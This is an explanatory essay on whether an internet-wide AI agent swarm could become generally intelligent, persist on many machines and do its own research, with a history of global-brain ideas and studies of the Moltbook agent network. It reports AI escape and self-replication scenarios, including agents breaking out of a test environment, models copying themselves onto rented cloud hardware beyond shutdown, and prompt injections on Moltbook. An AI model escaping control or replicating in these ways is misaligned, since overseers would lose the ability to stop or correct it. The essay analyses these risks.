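# Whether a general AI could emerge on the internet and become a swarm that does its own research

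## What the claim says and what it would take

A swarm of AI agents is a group of AI programs that share information and divide work toward a common goal, with or without a leader. AI companies run such swarms in tests, and hackers, some working for states, use them to automate attacks (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The open question is whether a swarm could also match skilled people across most intellectual work, keep running on computers spread over the internet, and improve itself through its own research and development.

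The question became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely as a group. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote after a July incident in which agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival company, got out of a test environment and broke into another company's servers.

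Reactions ranged from alarm to dismissal. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought an AI takeover of the internet unlikely any time soon, but said the fear would seem more realistic with evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. In October Anthropic published experiments on whether models could do this. Jessica Ji, a research analyst at Georgetown University, still said only that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet*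 (2026). By November the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was repeating a contact's theory that a superintelligence had caused a series of outages. Investigations pointed to more ordinary causes, which IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) lists as a router installation at the Federal Aviation Administration, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

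These people are not all arguing about the same thing. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. One could ask the same of "emerge" and "its own research". A botnet could do enormous damage without having general intelligence or improving anything, and a generally intelligent swarm could run in one company's data centre without hijacking anything.

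### The basic terms

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. During training, the program makes predictions over an enormous body of text, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Later stages of training adjust the weights in a similar way, using tasks and rewards. Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and a computer big enough to load them can run the model. The leading companies mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Models whose weights anyone may download and run are called open-weight models.

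Running a model takes far less computing than training it. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token (a word or part of a word) and about 6N to learn from one, because training must also work out how each weight contributed to the error. Most of the gap comes from the length of the training text, since training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For a model with 30 billion weights, training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while writing a million tokens, enough for several novels, takes about 6 × 10¹⁶, or one thirty-millionth as many. Training also takes more memory, because the computer has to hold several more numbers for each weight. Machines that share an ordinary training run must exchange updates constantly, whereas copies of a finished model can run on separate machines with no link between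 them. Although each use takes little computing, thousands of agents working around the clock would need a great deal in total.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal, whereas a model on its own answers once and stops. For example, an agent can read a file, run a program, look at the result and decide what to do next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that makes it an agent, such as its instructions, tool definitions, stored notes and stopping rules. The harness is ordinary text and code, which an agent can rewrite in minutes, but changing the model's weights requires training.

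A swarm is a group of many agents in contact with one another. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* that a swarm "divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent". A swarm can serve ordinary purposes, such as retrieving patient records and coordinating admissions at a hospital. In the same article, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares a swarm to a bee colony, which might be better viewed as a single mind. Whether any group of agents so far fits that comparison is disputed. The kind that worries people most is an *ownerless* swarm, which runs on computers without the knowledge or control of any person or organisation responsible for it.

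Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Some definitions set a lower bar. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

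### Three versions of the claim

In the unplanned version, nobody sets out to build a general mind. Companies and individuals connect many limited systems that pass work to one another, and at some point the whole can do what none of its parts can. Researchers call general ability that first appears in such a group "patchwork AGI". Genewein and colleagues take seriously the related possibility that a collective superintelligence could grow out of a market in AI services without anyone designing it, but the members of their collective are already AGIs. The unplanned version requires more of the network, because the general ability has to come from parts that lack it. Its ownership is also odd, since every part has an owner but the whole does not.

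In the assembled version, people build the swarm deliberately rather than leaving it to form by chance. They pick the agents, give them a shared memory and a way to divide tasks, and pay for the computers. This is the easiest version to test, since research groups can build such swarms and measure them. However, the swarm would start with owners and would need some further step to become independent of them.

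In the spreading version, a company trains a generally able model in the usual way, and the model then spreads to other computers. This is conceivable because AI systems can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, and that a copy can include the system's accumulated memory as well as its code. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, told Gulf News about one way this could happen. A system bent on its goal arranges to run on rented cloud hardware, and either pays for it or runs at the expense of customers who do not know it is there. Then, he said, nobody can unplug it. This version starts with a generally able model, so the doubt is whether the system could find and keep enough computers.

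### Five conditions for the full claim

The first requirement is *general ability*. The swarm as a whole, though not necessarily any single agent in it, has to do most intellectual work at the level of skilled people. Genewein and colleagues say current models are weak at continual learning, tasks with very long contexts, and robust planning. A swarm might make up for some of this by having agents leave notes for their successors, but notes are a poor substitute for learning if the successors can't tell which ones are wrong.

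The next requirement is *coordination*. The agents must divide work, combine results and stop one member's mistake from spreading to the rest, without human intervention. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI collectives often gain much more from working in parallel than from real specialisation. They treat it as an open question how far a group of near-identical models can exceed the sum of its members.

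*Presence on many machines* means having working copies on enough separately run computers that no single owner can end the swarm by switching off their own. An agent could achieve this by self-replication, which means placing a working copy of a model and its software on another computer. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra argued that the internet's variety protects it, because its routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. That is a good argument against an AI taking over the whole internet, but it has less force against a swarm that needs only some thousands of suitable machines.

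The condition of *resources* is that the AI has enough chips, memory, electricity and money to keep running and to grow. Thickstun told Gulf News that the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run. Serving the public does take data centres, but running a single copy takes far less computing power, though still more than most home computers have.

The last condition is that the swarm does its *own research and training*. It must find improvements, test them and use them to build better versions of itself, without a human team doing the work.

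The full claim requires one swarm to meet all five conditions at once, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Larger models tend to be more capable, but smaller ones are easier to move and host. Spreading copies over the internet makes a swarm hard to switch off, but the slow connections between them are poorly suited to ordinary training. So if a small model copies itself in one experiment and a large model does good research in a company's data centre in another, that does not show that one system can do both.

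### The ladder of research and development

"Its own research and development" can mean anything from an agent making small edits to its own instructions to a machine economy that makes chips. Four levels cover most of this range.

At the lowest level, the agent rewrites its harness (its tools and instructions) and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It needs a model to run, which may be someone else's, and a way to tell whether a change helped. The gains can be large at first. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sorted descriptions of Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. After each attempt, a second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the full log and wrote an improved harness. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% and then plateaued. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a general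 explanation for such plateaus: changing the harness explores what a fixed set of weights can already do, and raising that limit has so far required training.

The next step is to train an open-weight model further. In the *SIA* experiment, the second agent switched to training when progress stalled, and accuracy on the criminal-charges task rose to 70.1%. *SIA* reports that the training rewards came from running the agent's scripts against the test cases, so some of the last 20 points may reflect fitting to the test. Combining training with the harness also beat the harness alone on two other tasks, speeding up code for graphics chips and cleaning up noisy data from single cells. Paid access to a model is not enough for this step. The swarm needs its own copy of the weights, data-centre chips to train on, and a steady supply of tasks with answers it can check. Hebbar and colleagues kept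 the cost down by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the whole set.

Training a new leading model is a much bigger step. The swarm has no finished weights to start from, so it has to collect the data and do the full 6ND of computation, with N and D both very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and to keep up, a swarm would have to grow its own supply as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the engineering of a new model (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the run) from deciding which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. The second job is harder to hand over, since no test suite can check whether a question was the right one to ask. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,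 gives better than 60% odds that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

The top rung is making the hardware. AI already helps to design chips, and a design can cross the internet in seconds, but making the chip takes factories, materials, power and people (or robots). Genewein and colleagues expect the pace of physical manufacturing to dampen any cycle of self-improvement that depends on it. This rung requires control over part of the physical economy, while three lower rungs could in principle use existing computers.

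In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. This is not quite the same as climbing the ladder, because the improver must get better too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scheme that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015, which separates three kinds of self-change. A program may merely change itself, as some computer viruses do; improve its performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns; or improve its ability to improve, which no deployed system has convincingly done. *SIA* is an example of the second kind, because the agent working on the criminal cases got better while the Claude model improving it stayed the same. Every form of the loop also needs a trustworthy judge of what counts as better. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement has been strongest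 where a formal check exists, as in mathematics and code, and that nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results.

The main objection to the claim is that AI development depends on people, who choose the research, run the training and own the computers. Hebbar and colleagues call humans the bottleneck in building and improving AI, and their own system began with a task and a marking scheme that people had supplied. Anthropic's staff hand most of their coding to Claude, but the company reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that many observers think agents that carry out engineers' requests are still far from a system that improves itself. Thickstun told CBS News that advanced chips are scarce and subject to export controls, and that AI would need human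 help to get many more of them. Lee told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to maintain, whereas a swarm needs a model and the computing to run it. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because the provider of a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off, and someone still has to pay for the computing if the model is open-weight.

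## Early proposals for a mind made of the internet

The idea that communication networks could give humanity something like a shared mind is older than the web. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the computer scientist Valentin Turchin described humanity as a single organism, with communication channels as its nerves. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He listed four ways it might happen: large computer networks might "wake up" and become intelligent, computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, biologists might improve the human brain, or people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman.

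Vinge included the networks' users in his proposal. People would do most of the thinking, and the machines would help them share it. His example was Usenet, a system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity if their administrators couldn't help one another there. He expected the internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, to advance faster than the other ways of amplifying human intelligence.

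Vinge didn't describe how such a network would learn. He pointed to growing connectivity, bandwidth, storage and speed, and based his forecast largely on the trend in hardware. However, he didn't think hardware alone was enough, because he expected the software for a humanlike machine to take many false starts. He also said the forecast could fail if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and a machine mind might never emerge.

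### The global brain and its learning links

The "global brain" is the idea that the world's people and computers, joined by communication networks, form something like a single brain. Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, traced the idea to writers who saw society as an organism, those who wanted a universal store of knowledge, and those who expected a new level of consciousness. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, he complained that no proposal he had read made clear how the network would learn, think or solve problems.

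In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) proposed a mind in which web pages and the links between them would serve as the memory, and software agents moving along the links would serve as the thoughts. These agents were small search programs, far simpler than today's AI agents. If you wanted to know why your dog keeps licking the mirror, a search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" might find nothing. In the proposed system, each search word would start with a score and pass part of it to linked words, with more going along stronger links. The score would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass". A page about animals that like touching glass would then receive part of all three scores and rank near the top, even if it never mentioned dogs or mirrors.

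In this design, people would still write the pages, pose the problems and judge the answers. When the web detected a gap or contradiction in its knowledge, it would send questions to the people most likely to resolve it, and anyone who wanted answers might have to provide some in return. Heylighen and Bollen left open whether the users' conflicting goals could merge into one.

The memory was supposed to improve with use, and Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested this on a small network of 150 common English nouns. Every noun had a possible link to every other, and each link had a strength, S, which began as a small random number. A visitor saw one noun with its ten strongest links, chose the word that seemed most closely associated, moved to that word and chose again. When a visitor went from A to B and then to C,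 the program applied up to three rules:

- Frequency strengthened each link the visitor had followed: S(A,B) and S(B,C) each rose by 1.
- Transitivity strengthened the shortcut: S(A,C) rose by 0.5.
- Symmetry strengthened the way back: S(B,A) and S(C,B) each rose by 0.3.

For example, a visitor who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" adds 1 to each of those two links, 0.3 to each reverse link, and 0.5 to a new shortcut from "cat" to "cheese". If that dubious shortcut reaches the visible list and visitors ignore it, links that they do choose will overtake it. None of the rules subtracts anything, so a link falls in rank only when others gain.

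Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 volunteers each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run. The list for "mind" started with "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the network, it started with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". In the second run the words fell into nine sensible groups, including one for time and one for family and home. The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76%, even though the volunteers and random starting strengths were different. The researchers warned, however, that two runs were too few to prove stability. Popular words drew visitors away from the rest of the network, which left the less visited words poorly connected. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating routes back out of the popular words.

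At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run first gained strength from the network's shortcut or reverse rules, before visitors began choosing them directly. But the visitors already knew, for example, that thoughts are more closely related to minds than tables are. The rules usefully gathered this knowledge without requiring people to coordinate, but nobody tested whether the finished network could solve a problem. Bollen and Heylighen noted that the web of 1996 only stored information and had no way to correct its errors.

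### Goertzel's Webmind

Ben Goertzel, a former mathematics and computer science lecturer, wanted software to do much more of the thinking. *Creating Internet Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2001) set out a theory of how the internet could become a mind and described the design of a system called Webmind. He had been trying to build it since 1997 through a start-up, Webmind Inc.

In Webmind, a mind is a network of small programs that find patterns in one another. Goertzel describes its main parts in *Digital Intuition*. A node stands for something such as a word, a document, a table of numbers or an action. A link records a relationship between nodes and usually has two numbers, one for the relationship's strength and one for the system's confidence in it. Mobile agents called wanderers travel along the links, looking for patterns and building new links or nodes. Activity spreads through the network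 as in Heylighen and Bollen's design, but goals direct much of it towards whatever has helped achieve them before.

Suppose a trader asks what might move the price of copper. Webmind would create a node for the question. Wanderers would start there and link it to other nodes, perhaps a news story about a strike at a mine and a table of past prices. A reasoning agent might then connect strikes with shortages. Activity would spread from the question along all these links, and the system would return the most active nodes as its answer. To judge how well it had done, the system could use the trader's rating of the answer or count how often the trader had to rephrase the question.

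The main network was to run on a cluster of powerful computers, while a larger pool of weaker machines did background work. Engineers designed the kinds of agent, users supplied questions and feedback, and teachers were to raise a "Baby Webmind" in a simple simulated world of files and folders. Goertzel also planned a form of recursive self-improvement. Version 2.0, scheduled for December 2003, would understand its own source code and rewrite it to become more intelligent.

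The project never got that far. A 1994 prototype did little except use up the computer's memory. When the team built a larger version in 1998, Goertzel concluded that a self-organising network of agents was "not in itself a sufficient principle" for making a thinking machine. The team added specialised modules for reasoning, language, numerical data and other tasks. They also tried to have the system learn language from unlabelled text, but this didn't work well enough, so they used rules and examples that linguists had prepared instead.

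By early 2001 Webmind had millions of nodes and billions of links, and Goertzel estimated that 85–90% of the code for "real AI" existed. But in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) admitted that the system was hundreds of times too slow even to teach seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and it ran too slowly for the team to do enough experiments to tune them. The company, which at one point employed 130 people, closed on 2 April 2001. Investors had pulled back after the internet bubble burst, so the closure doesn't refute the design. Webmind's failure to learn language from text is better evidence against it, because the company still had money at the time.

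Goertzel later started OpenCog, an open-source AI project listed in *Goertzel CV May 2021*. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, which *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?* (Whatsertrade, 2026) describes as a decentralised marketplace for AI services. SingularityNET merged with three other cryptocurrency projects in 2024 to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, according to *ASI Alliance Chain Launch* (Noda, 2026). In November 2025 the alliance released early versions of two linked systems, described in *What exactly did SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance announce at Web Summit*. Hyperon is a framework for building AI agents, and ASI:Chain is a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) meant to connect them. In March 2026 Noda still described the chain as a network for developers.

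These projects continue the old ambition. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, writes that Hyperon can run on a worldwide network of machines with no central owner. He favours neural networks whose parts learn mainly from their neighbours, because he expects this to work on ordinary computers, without the huge data centres that leading AI companies use. He concedes that his approach is in many ways less mature than theirs, and general intelligence is still a hope for Hyperon. The people who join such a network also know what their computers are running, so it would not be an ownerless swarm.

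### Why connection is not enough

In the boldest versions of the idea, the internet should become intelligent once it has enough connections and computing power, because a brain is a network of fairly simple parts and the internet is a network of powerful ones. Passages from Goertzel's book on the website organism.earth come close to saying this. In them, Goertzel claims that the internet of 2001 already had all the computing power needed for a system surpassing human intelligence in many ways. But Goertzel also wrote that the web's components would first have to become agents that recognise patterns and can transform one another. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. Reschke, who reviewed *Creating Internet Intelligence*, thought the book neglected the question of what would happen when separately built software "brains" were combined.

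A language model before training is a good test of the inference. It has as many weights as the trained model and does the same amount of computing for each token, but its weights are random and it produces gibberish. Connections and computing power therefore can't explain the difference between the two. The noun network shows the same thing on a small scale. It had every possible link from the start, when "mind" led to "table".

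Training gives a system an *objective*, a measure of success that it can improve on. A language model is usually trained to minimize its loss, which for each token is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The internet has no comparable measure of how well it is thinking. Webmind did have an objective, user satisfaction, but one rating per answer is very little guidance for a system with billions of links. Ordinary text provides a correct answer to compare with a language model's prediction at every token.

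The system must also work out which of its many parts to change, a problem known as credit assignment. Bollen and Heylighen's basic rule handled this crudely. If a reader followed four links and ended on a useless page, all four grew stronger. They suggested withholding the reward when a reader immediately turned back, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* describes a later version that rewards links according to how interesting readers find the pages. Language models use a method called backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Training then adjusts each weight w by the rule

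w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. If raising a weight would increase the loss, the rule lowers it, and vice versa. This works even for weights many layers away from the output, whereas the link rules only rewarded connections on or next to the path a visitor took.

The early designs also lacked a *general learner*, a single method that can learn grammar, arithmetic, programming and many other skills from examples. The noun network could learn only which words belong together. Webmind had a broader range, but its designers had to build separate modules for different kinds of thinking and then make them work together.

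Today's language models partly support the idea of an internet mind, because they are general learners that companies trained largely on text from the internet. Heylighen and Bollen expected nearly all human knowledge to reach the web within years. They also predicted, largely correctly, that millions of contributors would spare AI researchers from having to write down common sense by hand. But the internet only collected the writing. The models learned in data centres, where companies chose the objective and ran the training.

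The reply changes the prospects for a network of agents. Developers can now put a capable language model at each node, which meets Goertzel's condition much better than his own wanderers did. So it is reasonable to ask whether the connected group could have general ability that no member has alone, as the patchwork AGI hypothesis proposes. But connecting trained models doesn't train them further, so unless someone retrains them, the group learns only through what it writes down. If a hundred agents work on a project that fails, the group still has to find out which decision or note caused the failure.

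## The patchwork AGI hypothesis and the Moltbook agent network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that researchers had paid too little attention to the possibility of a patchwork AGI. Most AI safety methods assume that one organisation will build the first AGI as a single system, and so can test it before release. If AGI instead formed from agents belonging to many companies, nobody would be able to test the whole system, and people might not notice straight away that it had formed.

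The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. In 2025 a model could answer hard scientific questions and then get an easy one wrong. Most models also struggled with software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. Developers work around these weaknesses by giving a model tools and instructions for one kind of job, which can make it worse at other kinds. This produces many agents with different strengths.

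Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the market to favour these specialists over a single general model. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if the best models become cheap, a specialist may still cost slightly less. Someone then has to send each job to the right agent, and much of the progress in AI would come from better ways of doing that. They liken the result to a market economy, in which prices coordinate people who each know only a small part of what is going on.

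Agents can trade work only if they can find and understand one another. A communication protocol gives them an agreed format for listing their skills, sending tasks and returning results, even if different companies built the agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents.

A patchwork AGI could form without anyone intending it. Suppose a shipping firm connects its customs agent to a translation agent, and a law firm then offers both of them access to an agent that drafts contracts. Each connection makes commercial sense by itself. After enough of them, the network might be able to handle a request to set up a business abroad, although no company had planned to sell that service. The network's abilities could grow slowly as new agents join, or jump when someone introduces better software for dividing up work. It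 might not need a central coordinator if agents can look up one another's skills and buy what they lack. People could also be part of the system, perhaps without knowing what the whole was doing.

The timing would depend on how hard it is to connect agents. Electricity and computers took a long time to raise productivity because organisations first had to change how they worked. If agents are equally hard to adopt, the network will stay sparse. If standards make adoption almost effortless, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards.

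The paper's May 2026 revision kept this argument and added criteria for recognising a patchwork AGI. The criteria are useful because without them one could call any busy network a patchwork. The revision also discussed the advantages that copies of one model have in coordinating, acknowledged that Eric Drexler had earlier described advanced AI as a collection of services, and rewrote the passage on human participants.

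### A chain of agents and its errors

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the request and plans the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings, and Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from them. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and Agent A turns everything into a summary. If Agent B can't run code and Agent D can't search, neither can produce the report alone.

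However, the agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A single capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do all four jobs. The example is more convincing if one model can't get all the access it needs, for instance because the records belong to a bank that lets only its own agent read them.

Chains also accumulate errors. Suppose Agent C reads a figure in thousands as if it were in millions. Agent D then calculates the trend correctly from the wrong number, and Agent A describes it in fluent prose. If a job has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 95% each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

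| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Checking makes multi-step work much more reliable. If a checker catches 80% of the wrong results, never rejects a right one, and sends each rejected step back for one more attempt, the reliability of a step rises from 95% to 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 98.8%. All ten steps in a chain then succeed about 89% of the time.

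Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult jobs, more of the other jobs will succeed than the formula predicts. But if the checker is a copy of the model that did the work, it may miss the model's mistakes, and the second attempt may repeat them.

### Group agents and the problem of copies

Genewein and colleagues describe how AI systems could form a *group agent*, a concept from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent has something like beliefs and goals, distinct from those of its members. A company is a familiar example, and a fully automated company would be the AI version.

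A group's view can differ from its members' views. For example, three agents must decide whether to buy from a supplier, and they agree to buy only if it is both reliable and cheap. The first agent thinks it is both, the second thinks it is reliable but expensive, and the third thinks it is cheap but unreliable. If they vote on each question separately, they decide by two to one that the supplier is reliable, and by two to one that it is cheap. The group therefore buys, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

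Genewein and colleagues argue that group intelligence in human organisations depends mainly on people working in parallel and on combining different specialisms, which lets a group do things that a uniform one can't. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel, but the report leaves open whether they can also gain the benefits of specialisation, perhaps by starting from different instructions.

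Combining models' answers helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If five models each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. A swarm of a thousand copies could therefore finish a thousand separate jobs quickly but be no better than one copy at a single hard problem.

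Copies do have an advantage in coordination. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others. An AI chief executive could, in some sense, talk to every employee, and if those employees were copies of it, they might also share its goals. A swarm of copies may therefore be easier to organise than a mixed group but have fewer new ideas.

### How Moltbook worked

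Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on these ideas. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents write posts, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, connects to chat apps and works with models from several companies. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it under another name two months before Moltbook launched.

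*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent takes part in Moltbook. Its owner installs a file of instructions, which adds Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. Every 30 minutes the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Agents earn nothing by taking part and do so because they are following the instructions.

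The site grew quickly and made headlines around the world. Agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months and found that only 184,909 agents had written anything. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

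Moltbook is a fair test of whether connecting many agents is enough to produce collective ability, but a poor test of the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, because the agents weren't buying or selling skills and had no common task. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that the agents did their main work elsewhere, as personal assistants and coding tools.

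### How much people steered the agents

Before a Moltbook agent posts anything, its owner writes files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, although some owners leave it much more freedom than others. In the experiment behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a timer woke each agent every 20 minutes to follow the same seven-step checklist, about 400 times in a week. No one had to operate the agents by hand, but the researchers had set the routine in advance.

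Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect a more direct kind of steering, in which a person tells an agent to post at a particular moment. The study covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over 14 days. Li's main idea was that an agent posts at regular intervals when a timer triggers it and at irregular ones when a person does. For each author with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, is 0 when posts are evenly spaced. Of 9,838 authors, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear.

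A security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours provided a check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than in the whole sample. This suggests that irregular agents tended to have attentive owners. However, promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the text of posts showed no significant relationship with timing.

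The percentages are still rough, because an agent can post irregularly without any human help. Suppose it wakes on a fixed schedule and has the same chance, q, of posting each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will be about √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. A more selective agent would fall into the unclear group. One long outage could push an otherwise regular agent above 1: twenty gaps of four hours and one of two days give a score of about 1.5. Weidener and colleagues also cite a study that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts, although Moltbook was supposed to have one. The method can also mistake human control for autonomy, because an owner can dictate everything an agent posts but leave the timing to a fixed schedule.

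The evidence about the famous episodes is stronger, and it suggests that the most striking signs of an emerging machine society are the ones most likely to have come from people. Ning Li looked for the origins of six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that posted at irregular times, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Journalists at 404 Media also found a security hole that let people post as any agent they liked. Before Moltbook intervened, four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

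### Whether the agents answered and learned from one another

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. The first comment typically arrived within a minute, but 91.4% of the agents that started threads never returned to them. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply ever received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Using a trained classifier, the researchers found no argumentative connection between comments and the posts above them in 64.6% of cases.

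Larger discussions had a little more structure. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of those with at least 25 comments were completely flat. But the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, and it barely grew as more agents joined. As on human sites, a few posts attracted most of the comments and interest in a post faded at a similar rate, but these patterns don't show that the agents were solving anything together.

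The instructions were partly responsible for the poor conversation. When Moltbook's developers changed a hard rule, such as a limit on posting, behaviour changed at once. General advice to vote for good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. In March a redesigned checklist halved the number of daily posts. The agents might well have returned to their threads if the checklist had included that step, so the figures describe this network rather than a fixed limit on what agents can do.

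Researchers disagree about how much the agents learned from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents did not adapt what they wrote to the votes and comments they received. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, picked up the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Both findings could be true if agents copied a community's style but took little from the content of the replies. Weidener and colleagues note that an agent that warns others against risky behaviour may be repeating what its model learned in safety training, rather than following a norm of the group.

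Even genuine imitation would fall well short of what a patchwork AGI needs, because its members would have to pass on useful discoveries and correct mistakes. An open network also spreads bad instructions. In the first three days, researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found 506 prompt injections on Moltbook, which are messages written to make an agent that reads them follow someone else's orders.

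### A direct test of joint ability

The best evidence on the hypothesis comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, who posted problems with known answers on Moltbook and waited to see what the other agents would do. They counted a group as collectively intelligent only if it beat its best member:

g > max(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ)

Here g is the group's score, and f₁ to fₙ are the scores its members would get alone. This standard is sensible because a network of one strong agent and a thousand weak ones adds nothing if it scores the same as the strong agent alone.

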